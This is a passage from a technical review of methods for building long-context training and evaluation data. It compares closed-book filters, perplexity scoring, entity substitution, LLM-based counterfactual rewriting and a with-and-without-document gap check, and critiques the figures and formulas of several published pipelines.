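| *Rufus-Air* | Search-agent training | The model in training, eight attempts | One correct response | About a quarter of 36,614 removed |
| *PARSER* | Long-context training | Qwen3.5-9B, three attempts | One fully correct response | At most 20 per cent of 41,027 removed |
| *RECON* | Evaluation | Three models, one attempt each | Correct responses from two models | 190 of 1,604 removed |

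The shares removed in *MemAgent* and *PARSER* are hard to compare, even though both papers draw on HotpotQA's training questions. Filtering with Qwen3.5-9B removed at most 20 per cent, against about half with the older models, although the newer and larger model would be expected to recall more answers. The difference may come from the number of attempts, the thinking mode or the prompts, but neither paper tests which.

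*QwenLong-L1.5* has the clearest example of a filter for documents rather than web searches. The team collected 82,175 documents, including code, annual reports, textbooks and novels, and used language models to write questions about them. In the *knowledge grounding check*, a model tries each question without its source document, and the team discards the question if the model succeeds. In a second test, the *contextual robustness check*, the team adds irrelevant documents to the context and discards the question if every attempt then fails.

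It makes sense to use the two checks together, because the grounding check removes questions that can be answered without the right document, and the robustness check removes questions that can no longer be answered when that document is placed among others. A question that fails the robustness check may be too hard, or it may be ambiguous. For example, "What was the company's revenue in 2013?" has one answer when the context is one annual report, but several when it is ten.

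The whole pipeline cut the data from 42,700 samples to 14,100. The report attributes this to difficulty filtering and the removal of duplicates and overlap with test sets, but does not give the grounding check's share. It also leaves out which model answers the questions in that check and how many times it tries each one. The number of attempts matters because some questions are multiple-choice, including a four-option question about a detective novel, and a model can get these right by guessing.

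The trained model averaged 71.82 across six long-context benchmarks, up from 61.92 before training. The report's ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient at a time) vary the learning algorithm, the way the team balances different tasks, and the stages of training, but none isolates the grounding check. The 9.9-point gain therefore shows that a recipe containing the check can work well, but not whether it would have worked as well without the check.

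*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that when the synthetic long-context data consisted only of questions about supplied documents, the model came to rely on those documents too heavily. The paper describes this as a risk in search, where many of the retrieved pages are irrelevant. It measures the effect by comparing the model's accuracy on factual questions with and without added documents that do not contain the answer. The paper does not test a closed-book filter, but such a filter also shifts the data towards questions that depend on a document. A developer who uses one may want to keep some questions to be answered from memory elsewhere in the training data.

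### RECON and its closed-book floor

The best-documented filter of this kind cleans a test set rather than training data. *RECON* started with 1,604 questions about 24 invented case files on crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. Moharir and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each try every question once without the file, and removed any question that at least two of the models answered correctly. This removed 190 questions (11.8 per cent) and left 1,414.

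A program builds the facts of each case and a language model turns them into prose, so no solver could have memorised the files. Solvers could still answer the 190 questions through luck, clues in the wording or general knowledge of how such cases tend to go, so the researchers call them "priors-guessable". Developers therefore have a reason to run a closed-book test even when their documents are entirely new.

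Discarding a question only when at least two models answer it correctly reduces the effect of lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently on a single-answer question with six options, two or more would be right only 7 per cent of the time. However, the filter keeps any question that just one of the models can answer. This is reasonable for a benchmark that many different models will take, but less so for a training set, where only the student's knowledge matters.

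Moharir and colleagues report a closed-book floor of 5.7 per cent accuracy on the questions that remain after filtering, compared with 22.4 per cent for the best system that reads the case files as text. They warn that this floor is biased downwards. The same three models were used to filter the questions and to measure the floor, so the remaining set excludes most of the questions they had answered correctly. At least two of the three models answered each removed question correctly, which adds at least 7.9 percentage points to the models' average closed-book accuracy on the original 1,604 questions.

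Developers of training data can make the same mistake when they test a filtered set on the model that filtered it. The filter has already removed the questions that model answered without the document, so its failure on the rest is almost no evidence of how many can still be answered from memory. A fairer check would use a model that wasn't involved in the filtering, or new attempts by the same model.

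### Scoring answers or scoring perplexity

Instead of asking for an answer, a developer can measure how well the model predicts the stored one, as Goyal and colleagues did with their perplexity filter. If the stored answer has $n$ tokens and the model, without the document, gives the $i$-th of them a probability of $p_i$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity gives every token equal weight. Suppose an answer has nine tokens of phrasing and one token that states the fact. If the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each phrasing token and 0.01 to the fact, the perplexity is 1.9. If the phrasing is less predictable (0.3 per token) but the fact has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 3.0. A filter that removes the samples with the lowest perplexity would therefore discard the first sample, though the model is unlikely to supply its fact without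 the document, and keep the second, though the model probably can. Scoring the answer the model itself generates would avoid both errors.

Perplexity works better than a closed-book test on long answers that the model can only partly recall, such as the earlier list of five goalscorers, which a closed-book test would treat as unknown. It also gives a graded score, so the developer can decide how much data to discard, and it takes one pass through the stored answer, with no judge or repeated attempts.

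Calculating perplexity requires the probability the model assigns to each token, which companies often do not provide for closed models. An answer test works with any model that accepts questions, but it needs a reference answer or rubrics and a reliable way to apply them. The attention score that Wang, Bai and colleagues used requires access to the model's internals, and it measures how strongly an answer draws on the user's text, not whether the model could have answered without it.

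The training method is probably the best guide to choosing between perplexity and a closed-book test. Perplexity suits supervised fine-tuning, because it measures how well the student model can already predict the stored answer without the document. For reinforcement learning, a closed-book test scored by the same judge as in training comes closest to what the training will reward.

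## The case for changing the document so that memory gives the wrong answer

A closed-book filter discards the HTTPS question because the model can answer it from memory. A developer can keep the question by changing the port in the specification to 6128. The model still has to read a technical standard, but the answer it remembers is now wrong.

When a model given the original specification answers 443, an observer can't tell whether it read the number there or remembered it. Changing the number in the document to 6128 lets the observer tell which source the model followed. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) goes further, arguing that only a contradiction can separate real context-following from "incidental agreement". This is right for documents the model has memorised but a little too strong in general, since a model that answers 7302 about the private pump almost certainly got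 it from the manual.

The contradiction also changes what training rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the target is now 6128, which the student can't predict well from its weights. In reinforcement learning, the memorised answer, 443, earns no reward. Rewriting also keeps data that a filter would discard, possibly a lot of it, since *MemAgent* discarded about half of its questions.

### Entity substitution

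*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard method. It selects questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replaces every occurrence of that answer in the passage with another entity, which becomes the new correct answer. In the paper's example, the edited passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

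The main version draws the replacement at random from answers of the same type elsewhere in the dataset. Human graders found 84 per cent of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98 per cent of the originals, and picked out the intended answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent. So substitution makes some questions harder even for people, who presumably aren't confusing the passage with something they memorised.

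To measure which source a model follows, Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions it had answered correctly before the swap. If the model then gives the original answer to a share $p_o$ of them and the substitute to a share $p_s$, its *memorisation ratio* is

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Suppose a model gives the old answer to 20 questions out of 100, the new answer to 50 and something else to 30. Its ratio is 20/70, or 29 per cent. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, although such answers were common in the experiments. For instance, when an altered passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

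*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio is uninformative if the model may never have known the original answer. It is therefore important to keep only the questions the model first got right.

Longpre and colleagues mostly tested T5, an older Google model, after fine-tuning it on Natural Questions. Its ratio was 29.5 per cent on the questions it had trained on, but only 1.5 per cent on new questions whose answers were absent from the training set. Most of what the model recalled in this experiment therefore came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The ratio rose with model size, and in the largest version (11 billion parameters) it also rose for the unseen answers.

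They then added altered passages to the training data, equal to a quarter of its size. The ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent. Accuracy on *unaltered* passages rose from 32.9 to 40.0 per cent for questions with unseen answers, and from 21.4 to 25.8 per cent on a separate set of news questions. This is decent evidence that substitution can improve ordinary reading, although Goyal and colleagues later saw SQuAD accuracy fall when they added counterfactual samples to Alpaca.

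### Faithfulness-QA, step by step

Ju and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They started from SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents, and ran every sample through a fixed procedure:

1. **Build an entity bank.** A *named-entity recogniser*, which is a program that tags names, places, dates and so on, goes through 19,035 SQuAD passages. It collects 76,953 distinct entities of eight types.
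2. **Match the answer.** The program looks for a tagged entity in the passage that is identical to the answer. Failing that, it accepts one that contains the answer or is contained in it, or one that overlaps at least half of the answer's characters.
3. **Replace it.** The program draws a random entity of the same type from the bank, with up to five attempts to find one between 0.3 and 3 times the length of the original. It then replaces every occurrence of the original entity in the passage.
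4. **Check the result.** The new entity must appear in the altered passage, must not have appeared in the original, and must have at least two characters. The passage must have changed and must be at least 50 characters long. The old entity must have occurred no more than ten times.

This takes about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer and uses no language model. It produced 99,094 samples from 174,640, a yield of 56.7 per cent.

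Of the 75,546 discarded samples, 64 per cent were lost at the matching step because their answer, such as a descriptive phrase, a common noun or a yes or no, matched no named entity. This seriously restricts training on long documents, where a developer may want to ask why a rule has an exception or how a procedure works. Another 16 per cent were recorded as "no replacement in bank". The bank holds more than a thousand entities of each type, so the length rule must have rejected all five draws.

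The samples that survive can be strange. In one passage, the actor David Soul, who was born in Chicago, is instead born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox become the Amritsar White Sox. The program doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations either, so a woman who replaces a man may still be called "he" in the next sentence.

One of the three examples that Ju and colleagues print looks wrong. The question asks which island group uses the rufiyaa, and the new answer is Sri Lanka, but the altered passage still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. Perhaps the program matched a longer name that contained "Maldives" and replaced only that. The checks in step 4 would not catch this, because none of them requires the old answer to be gone from the passage.

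Ju and colleagues report that 200 randomly chosen samples all passed a quality audit. But all 200 came from SQuAD, so the audit did not cover the half of the dataset that contains the Maldives example. The audit was also automatic, and two of its four tests repeated checks that every sample had already passed. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not measure whether the text makes sense. Longpre and colleagues used human grading, which put fluency at 84 per cent and is probably a better guide to what random swaps produce.

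They also did not train a model on the dataset, leaving that to future work. (An AI agent did the research and drafted the paper, with humans supervising and proofreading.) The procedure also doesn't check whether a model knew the original answer. If the model didn't know it, the swap creates no conflict, and the sample depends on its document no more than before.

### Incoherent documents and models that correct them

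A training document that places Amritsar in Illinois is implausible, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that such implausibility can greatly affect what a model does. They gave ChatGPT a sentence in which London, "USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and asked for the capital of the USA. ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. All the models they tested often answered from memory on such swaps, even though the prompt told them to use the evidence supplied.

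Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting each false answer. One states that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and describes its royal palace. The models followed these coherent passages much more readily. So some of the behaviour that earlier researchers put down to strong memory was a reaction to text that contradicted itself.

They also checked more carefully than Ju and colleagues that each model had a memory to contradict. They first asked the model each question without evidence and dropped the question if the model said it didn't know. They then showed the model its own recalled background as evidence, and dropped the question if the answer changed. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer, and a manual review of 200 examples found that this checking model was right 99 per cent of the time.

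Incoherent documents create a further risk in training. If every counterfactual document contains a name that plainly doesn't belong, the student could learn to copy names that look out of place and keep answering from memory when a document looks normal. That would fit Goyal and colleagues' finding that counterfactual training helped on similar biographies but not on altered quotations, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

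*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), which studies questions with several supporting passages, reports that models favoured the original answer when only some of the passages had been altered. Even when all of them had been altered, some memorisation remained (2 to 15 per cent). A replacement answer of the same type as the original may also not make sense. For example, "Heartbreak Hotel" replaced the answer to a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving.

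A model sometimes reads the altered text and corrects it. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise them. With one alteration method, GPT-4o silently restored the true entity in just over 5 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in about half as many. For entities in the first quarter of a text, GPT-4o's rate was 11.8 per cent. Telling the models to use only the given text roughly halved the corrections. Some summaries contained both the true entity and the false one, so the model had evidently read the false one.

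A model that still answers 443 when given the altered specification may have read the page and decided it was wrong, rather than ignored it. A developer of training data can mostly tolerate this ambiguity, because the reward is zero either way. It's a bigger problem for someone using the answer to measure whether a model reads the page.

### Replacement by human annotators

People who alter text by hand can avoid many of the mistakes that a program makes. For the long-context benchmark LV-Eval, Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024) hired five master's students to alter questions by hand. An annotator chose keywords or phrases in a question and its answer and wrote a substitute for each. Once the substitutes had replaced the originals throughout the context, the annotator read the result and revised the substitutes until no conflicts remained.

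The guidelines told annotators to change as many words as possible, avoid synonyms, and prefer words that have none, since a missed synonym would leave the old fact in place. The altered text could contradict common knowledge as long as it was internally consistent. The annotators could also change the question, which Longpre and colleagues' program could not, so that it pointed less directly at the fact the model remembered.

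The table gives scores out of 100 on the benchmark's Wikipedia questions. The scores with documents are for contexts of about 16,000 words.

| Model | Without documents: before, after | With documents: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-200k | 16.1, 6.1 | 30.7, 23.8 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 12.2, 5.0 | 28.5, 21.3 |

Replacement cut the closed-book scores by more than half. ChatGLM3 lost about 7 points both with and without the documents, as we would expect if those points had come from memory. Yi lost 10 points without the documents and 7 with them. These are small models from 2023, and a current model would probably have recalled more before the replacement.

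The work took 19 person-days for about 560 questions, or roughly 30 questions per person per day. That is manageable for a benchmark, but a training set of 10,000 questions would take more than 300 person-days at the same rate, so a developer of training data would want to automate the work.

Yuan and colleagues also warn that training on their altered texts might teach a model false common-sense facts. This risk applies to counterfactual training in general. A student that sees the altered specification many times may learn that HTTPS uses port 6128. Renaming the protocol as well, as in the Velden sample, should reduce the risk, because the student then associates the false number with a made-up name.

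### LastingBench

*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process, using language models to detect which questions a model may have memorised, find the evidence for the answer and rewrite that evidence. The method is meant to repair benchmarks, but a developer could run the same steps on training data. The main tests use HotpotQA and similar sets of questions about long texts.

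Detection combines three tests, and failing any one of them marks a question as leaked:

- **Remove the context.** This is a closed-book test, and a correct answer counts as leakage.
- **Rephrase the question.** The model gets the full context and a question with the same meaning in different words. A wrong answer counts as leakage.
- **Contradict the question.** The model gets the full context and a question whose meaning now conflicts with the original. Giving the original answer counts as leakage.

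Without the context, GPT-4o still correctly answered 41 per cent of the questions in HotpotQA and 27 per cent of those in MuSiQue, whose questions are harder to answer without combining several facts. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 26 per cent in HotpotQA and 9 per cent in MuSiQue. On contradictory HotpotQA questions, Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer 40 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 18 per cent.

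To find the evidence, a strong reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1) answers the rephrased question from the full context, showing its reasoning. The program combines the reasoning, question and answer into one search query and retrieves the most similar chunks of the context. DeepSeek-R1 then has to answer from those chunks alone, and if it can't, the search runs again. This is a sensible way to find evidence spread over several places, because the reasoning includes intermediate facts missing from the question.

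A model then writes several counterfactual versions of these chunks, and the program puts the version with the best score back into the context. In one example, the rewrite changes Dubai to Mars. For comparison, Fang and colleagues also rewrote the evidence around a random alternative answer. The table shows the share of HotpotQA questions answered correctly.

| Model | No context | Original context | Random rewrite | Counterfactual rewrite |
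|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The drops are large, and across the ten models compared, the random rewrite accounts for about three-quarters of the average drop. The more elaborate rewrite lowers most models' scores further, but Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on it (0.48) than on the random one (0.42).

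It is hard to say how much of the drop occurs because models can no longer rely on memory. Some of the drop may come from passages that no longer fit together, since human graders were 9 points worse at finding the intended answer after Longpre and colleagues' much simpler swaps. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o fell from 0.51 to 0.39, but Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.23 to 0.33. Removing a memorised answer shouldn't help a model, so the rewriting must also have made some questions easier.

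Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned four models on the original and rewritten versions of another dataset, 2WikiMQA. Training error was higher on the rewritten data, and they take this to mean that models are less likely to memorise it. The new answers are therefore harder to predict, but training error doesn't measure whether the models learned to read better.

### Two doubtful steps in LastingBench

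The rephrasing test is a poor detector of memory. Fang and colleagues say they count a failure on the rephrased question as leakage only if the model got the original question right. Their published algorithm omits this condition, so it also flags questions the model can't answer in either form. GPT-4o got 57 per cent of the rephrased HotpotQA questions right, so this test alone would flag the other 43 per cent.

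Even with the condition restored, a failure may show only that the model is sensitive to wording. When Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with aliases, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", at least 15 per cent of the model's answers matched neither name, though some were other forms of the right one. Rephrasing also raised some models' scores, which should not happen if it works by disrupting memory. On 2WikiMQA, Phi-4 rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and Claude 3 Haiku from 0.60 to 0.70, while Qwen3-8B fell from 0.83 to 0.50.

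The contradiction test has a similar weakness, because the context still contains the original answer. A model that misreads the question could copy that answer.

DeepSeek-R1 flagged 61 per cent of MuSiQue this way, while the nine models that took the closed-book test on it scored between 7 and 27 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 may remember more than they do, but many of the flagged questions probably weren't memorised. This error does fairly little harm to training data, since it mostly means rewriting some documents unnecessarily. But 61 per cent is probably far too high as an estimate of how much of MuSiQue has leaked.

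The score that selects among rewrites has a more basic problem. For a question $q$ and a candidate rewrite $C_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(q)-\mathrm{PPL}(q\mid C_i)$$

where PPL is perplexity. Fang and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign of stronger contradiction with the model's memory. But the first term is the same for every candidate, so the program just picks the rewrite that makes the *question* most predictable. The answer, old or new, doesn't appear in the formula.

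Suppose the question "Which port does an HTTPS server listen on?" has a perplexity of 20 by itself. One rewrite reads "The port an HTTPS server listens on is 6128" and lowers the perplexity to 4, for a score of 16. Another reads "Secure web traffic arrives at 6128" and lowers it to 12, for a score of 8. Both contradict memory equally, but the first scores higher because it repeats the question's words, which also makes the answer easier to find. The true sentence, with 443 instead of 6128, would also score about 16. To measure contradiction, the program would have to take the answer into account, for example by calculating how far each rewrite lowers the probability the model assigns to 443.

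## The case for combining rewriting with a check with and without the document

The score that LastingBench uses to choose a rewrite doesn't show whether a model can still answer from memory. A developer can test this directly by asking each question twice, once with the rewritten document and once without it. AllSpark does this for its training data and keeps a sample only if the document makes a large enough difference to the answer.

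A rewrite may leave the remembered fact untouched, or it may damage the document so badly that nobody can answer the question from it. Asking the question with and without the document can catch either failure.

### From public document to training sample

The pipeline has six steps, and no human annotators take part:

1. **Collect documents.** The team gathered 3,515 public documents and preferred recent ones, which a model is less likely to have trained on.
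2. **Rewrite them.** A language model changes names, numbers and structure throughout each document. The team calls this *deep rewriting*.
3. **Write questions.** A model writes up to three questions about the rewritten document, with at least seven rubrics for each.
4. **Answer them.** The teacher answers with the document in its context, and the pipeline stores the teacher's reasoning along with its answer.
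5. **Run the gap check.** The pipeline compares the pass rates with and without the document.
6. **Retry once.** A sample that fails gets one more attempt.

The AllSpark team based its choice of documents on CL-bench, the reading benchmark on which it later tests its student. Dou and colleagues sort the benchmark's contexts into 18 subcategories, such as game mechanics, finance and technical standards. The AllSpark team found documents for 16 of them. The other two consist mostly of conversations in which an AI agent carries out a task, and few such conversations are public.

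The sources range from obscure to very well known. The game rules come partly from the publisher GMT Games, and the financial documents from company filings and the US Federal Reserve. But the collection also includes texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books that most large models have probably trained on. Preferring recent documents doesn't help much with these books, so preventing models from answering from memory depends more on the rewriting.

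To guard against memorisation, the experts who built CL-bench also used recent material and altered existing documents, and they invented other content outright. They needed about 20 hours for each context and its questions. At that rate, 3,515 documents would take about 70,000 hours, which is the main practical reason to have a model do the rewriting.

### What deep rewriting changes

Entity substitution, as in Faithfulness-QA, starts from an existing question and swaps its answer. Deep rewriting changes the whole document before any questions are written. It renames things, changes numbers, renumbers sections and shuffles lists, so a question written afterwards has a good chance of being about something that changed. Because the model writes each question and its rubrics from the altered text, the answer doesn't have to be a named entity, and questions can also cover how a procedure works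 or when an exception applies.

The AllSpark team quotes part of the teacher's reasoning about one rewritten standard but doesn't name the original. It is almost certainly RFC 9946, *The UDP Speed Test Protocol* (Morton, Ciavattone and Geib, 2026), or a late draft of it, since several phrases match closely. RFCs are the numbered memos that contain most internet standards, and this one defines a way to measure the speed of an internet connection. Comparing the two texts shows what the rewrite did.

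| Detail | In RFC 9946 | In the rewritten standard |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the protocol | UDPSTP | DTPP |
| Transport protocol underneath | UDP | DGP |
| Port number | 24601 | 35791 |
| Field that holds a temporary port | testPort | probePort |
| Protocol overview | Section 4 | Section 7 |
| Firewall settings | Section 5.5 | Section 8.5 |
| Setup request | Section 6.1 | Section 9.1 |
| Port registration | Section 12.1 | Section 15.1 |

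The changes are much more coherent than those in a passage that places Amritsar in Illinois. Every section number in the table has gone up by three, and the new names are used consistently in different parts of the document. Even UDP, which has been part of the internet since 1980, has a new name.

The renumbering also lets a reader see from a citation that the teacher took at least the section number from the page. The port number is in Section 12.1 of the original, so if the teacher cites Section 15.1 for it, it can't have memorised that section number from the original.

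The sentences have changed much less. Morton and colleagues describe testPort as a two-byte field that the client sets to zero in the Test Setup Request and the server fills in when it responds. The teacher's notes describe probePort in nearly the same words, and the names of the two messages are unchanged. A model that knew the original well might recognise it from these and could then answer a question about the field's purpose from memory, because the rewrite changed the field's name but not its purpose. Even a careful rewrite therefore needs to be tested afterwards.

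### The three conditions of the gap check

Let $w$ be the pass rate with the document and $c$ the pass rate without it. The pipeline keeps a sample only if

$$w\ge 0.60,\qquad c\le 0.30,\qquad w-c\ge 0.40$$

The condition on $w$ removes questions that the teacher can't answer well even with the document, perhaps because the rewrite introduced a contradiction or a rubric is wrong. A closed-book filter keeps all of these questions, because a model also fails them without the document. The condition on $w$ would probably remove Faithfulness-QA's faulty Maldives sample, whose passage contradicts its stored answer.

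The condition on $c$ is a closed-book test with a graded score, and the condition on $w-c$ requires a minimum gap between the two rates. With ten rubrics, the conditions work out like this:

| Rubrics passed with the document | Rubrics passed without it | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.4 | Kept |
| 6 | 3 | 0.3 | Rejected, because the gap is too small |
| 6 | 2 | 0.4 | Kept |
| 10 | 4 | 0.6 | Rejected, because memory supplies too much |
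| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | Rejected, because the answer is too poor |

The gap condition changes the result of the "gap check" in very few cases. If $w$ is at least 0.70 and $c$ is at most 0.30, the difference is automatically at least 0.40. The condition therefore matters only when $w$ is between 0.60 and 0.70, where it lowers the limit on $c$ to $w-0.40$. At $w=0.60$, for example, the closed-book rate $c$ can be at most 0.20.

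With a small number of rubrics it matters even less often. A question with seven rubrics needs five passes to reach 0.60, and five out of seven is already 0.71, so the gap condition can never reject anything. The same is true of nine rubrics. With eight, it rejects exactly one combination that the other two conditions allow, which is five passes with the document and two without. (Anyone who codes this check should compare whole numbers of rubrics. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic puts 0.7 minus 0.3 very slightly below 0.4, and would reject the seven-and-three sample.)

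A pass rate can detect partial memory that an all-or-nothing score would miss. Dou and colleagues report that a model solved less than 1 per cent of CL-bench's tasks without the context, but a task counts as solved only if the answer satisfies every rubric, and the average task has about 16. If a model had a 70 per cent chance of satisfying each of 16 independent rubrics from memory, it would satisfy all of them about once in 300 attempts. So a model could remember a fair amount and still solve almost no tasks. This matters because the AllSpark team traced more than half of CL-bench's contexts to public documents. The gap check would easily reject a question on which the model had that 70 per cent chance.

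The pass rate depends on what the rubrics test. The question about RFC 6979, the 2013 memo on digital signatures, required the teacher to write one complete sentence, start it with a set phrase and put the memo's number in bold. A model can do all of this without seeing the memo. If four rubrics out of ten were about form, a model with no information about the document could still score 0.40, and the check would discard a good sample. The team avoids this problem by counting only "content rubrics" in the closed-book score for this question. Any developer who copies the check should also separate rubrics about content from those about form.

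The check also depends on which model takes the closed-book test. The team's main teacher, Qwen3.8-2.4T, scored 49.6 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while the untrained student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 20.9. Testing the teacher is therefore the cautious choice. It will reject some samples that the student could not have answered from memory, but should let through few that the student could have.

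### Failed samples and the retry

The gap check rejected 32.5 per cent of samples at the first attempt, so rewriting alone would have put many unsuitable samples into the training set, even with a rewriter that makes changes throughout the document. This is probably the best argument for combining the two methods. The figure includes different kinds of failure, though, and a question that the teacher can't answer from the document needs a different remedy from one that it can answer without the document.

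Most of these samples seem to pass on the retry. The 3,515 documents have at most three questions each, so there were at most 10,545 initial samples, and the final set has 9,625. If 32.5 per cent of the initial samples failed, at least 73 per cent of those failures must have passed the second time.

A retry could fix a real fault if it uses a new question or a more thorough rewrite. If the question and the document stay the same, it mostly gives a borderline sample another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a model answering from memory satisfies each of ten independent rubrics with a probability of 0.4. Its expected closed-book rate is 0.40, which is over the limit, but it will score 0.30 or less 38 per cent of the time. Over two attempts, the chance of at least one such score is 62 per cent.

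Repeated attempts had the opposite effect in Rufus-Air's filter, because each attempt was another chance to remove the question. A developer could get the benefits of both by rewriting a failed sample, then running the check without the document several times and using the highest score.

### Answers that fail some of their rubrics

With a threshold of 0.60, an answer can fail up to 40 per cent of its rubrics and still become training data. This does little harm in reinforcement learning, where the student writes its own answers. In supervised fine-tuning, though, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

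In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also train a student on a teacher's reasoning about long documents, but they use a much stricter filter. They keep a piece of reasoning only if a judge finds that it satisfies every rubric. Their documents are invented, altered or obscure. They hide the reference answer and the rubrics from the teacher, because a teacher that has seen the answer may write a justification for it instead of working it out. When an attempt fails, they show the teacher one of the failed rubrics, ask it to try again, and check the new attempt against all the rubrics.

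Of 25,060 pieces of reasoning, 21,297 (85 per cent) passed. Jin and colleagues then chose one for each of 4,179 questions, favouring reasoning that was evenly difficult for the student model from step to step and that made the correct answer more predictable. The strict standard therefore eliminated no questions, though there were about six attempts at each to choose from.

If AllSpark's questions were as hard as CL-bench's, this rule, which requires an answer to satisfy every rubric, might have discarded three-quarters of its data, starting with the hardest questions. AllSpark's main teacher satisfies every rubric on only 23.9 per cent of CL-bench tasks. Even an answer with a 90 per cent chance of satisfying each of seven independent rubrics will satisfy all seven less than half the time. AllSpark's lower threshold of 0.60 is a reasonable compromise for hard questions, although it seems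 low for answers that a model will be trained to imitate. Sampling several answers and keeping the best would be an obvious improvement.

Jin and colleagues' filter has the reverse gap, since none of its stages tests the teacher on the question without the document. They use "leakage" to mean the teacher seeing the answer or the rubrics, not remembering the document. If the teacher recalls a fact correctly from pretraining and the document agrees, the reasoning can pass every rubric. To prevent this, they rely on the novelty of their documents and on a prompt that tells the teacher to extract the relevant rules from the document before reasoning.

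### Rewriting as a way to change the teacher's reasoning

Counterfactual data is usually meant to teach a model a behaviour. Ju and colleagues, for example, built Faithfulness-QA to train models to follow the context when it conflicts with memory. The AllSpark team instead rewrites documents to make the teacher reason from the text. The false port number only has to keep the teacher from answering from memory while it writes the training data, not teach the student which source to prefer in a conflict.

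This makes sense because the student is trained to predict the teacher's reasoning as well as its answer, so two samples with equally correct answers can teach quite different habits. If the teacher already knows the answer, it may state it after a few lines of reasoning, and the student learns to do the same. If the teacher has to find the relevant sections, compare them and work out what follows, the student is trained on those steps too.

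The team has some evidence that students pick up their teacher's habits. It trained the same student on answers from three teachers, then measured how long each model reasoned on CL-bench.

| Teacher | Teacher's median reasoning (tokens) | Student's median reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2,821 | 2,936 |

The student's median was already 3,026 tokens before this training, so the GLM-5.2 row is weak evidence. The Qwen3.8 row is more convincing, because the student reasoned for about two and a half times as long after training as before. Length is still a crude measure of a habit, since a student could imitate long reasoning without reasoning carefully.

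The stated purpose also makes the pipeline less vulnerable to some objections to counterfactual training. Goyal and colleagues' altered biographies didn't improve results on quotations, which is a serious problem if the aim is a general preference for context but less so if it is good examples of reading. All the documents in this data are rewritten, though, so the student could still learn something peculiar to them. Its score on CL-bench rose from 13.7 to 22.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, but that result is for the whole pipeline and can't be credited to the rewriting alone.

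### Evidence from reasoning length and two traces

To test whether rewriting changes the teacher's reasoning, the team randomly selected 320 documents and had Qwen3.8 write questions and answers from the original text. The question-writing instructions were the same as for the rewritten documents. The teacher's median reasoning length was 2.6K tokens on the originals and about 50% longer, 4.0K, on the rewritten versions.

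The difference is large and in the direction the team's explanation predicts. But the teacher wrote new questions for the originals, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Unfamiliar names and any inconsistencies left by the rewrite could also make the teacher write more without reading more carefully.

A teacher could also produce a long piece of reasoning by searching its memory rather than reading the document. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes most of the benefit of reasoning on simple factual questions to better recall, rather than to breaking the question into steps. One explanation it examines is that writing down related facts first makes the right answer easier for a model to retrieve.

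The contents of the reasoning are more informative than its length. The team illustrates the contents with two traces, one of which answers the question about RFC 6979. Both traces come from the same teacher and answer questions about facts in a technical standard.

| | Original document | Rewritten document |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | RFC 6979, on digital signatures | Apparently RFC 9946, on speed tests |
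| Published | August 2013 | April 2026 |
| Facts involved | Author, date and category | Port number and how the protocol uses it |
| Reasoning length | 584 tokens | 2,905 tokens |
| Score without the document | 100 per cent | 17 per cent |

The teacher cites sections of the rewritten standard 39 times. It finds the port number in Section 15.1, then goes through the overview, the firewall settings and the setup request to see how the protocol uses it. The original standard has a different port number and covers each of these topics under a different section number, so the teacher must have taken the new numbers from the rewritten version.

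On RFC 6979, the teacher drafts the answer before checking it against the title page. The team interprets this as recall followed by verification, and the perfect closed-book score shows that recall would have been enough. However, the memo was also in the teacher's context, so the order of the steps suggests but doesn't prove that the answer came from memory.

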